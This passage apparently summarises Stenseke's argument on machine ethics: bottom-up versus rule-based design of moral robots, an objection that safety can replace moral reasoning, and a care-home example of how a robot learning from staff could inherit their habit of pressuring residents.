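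"Bottom-up" here describes where designers begin, so the finished robot could still contain explicit rules. Stenseke distinguishes three kinds of moral machine: causal engines that calculate consequences, rule-followers and moral learners. His preference for bottom-up design therefore conflicts with programming a theory in isolation, but allows designers to write down a rule that nurses already use and check that the robot follows it.

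He also argues that people can't properly judge whether moral machines are desirable until they have concrete designs, and that engineers need critics to ask whether a machine should exist at all. He accepts part of an objection from Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who argue that safety alone can achieve many of the benefits of moral machines. For example, a car that rarely gets into dangerous situations won't often have to choose whom to harm.

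Human practice is a better starting point than an abstract theory when people have learned from experience and can explain what they do, but a poor one when they have adopted a habit for their own convenience. If the staff of a care home routinely pressure residents who refuse their pills until they give in, a robot that learned from them would do the same, and observing that home for longer would not correct it.
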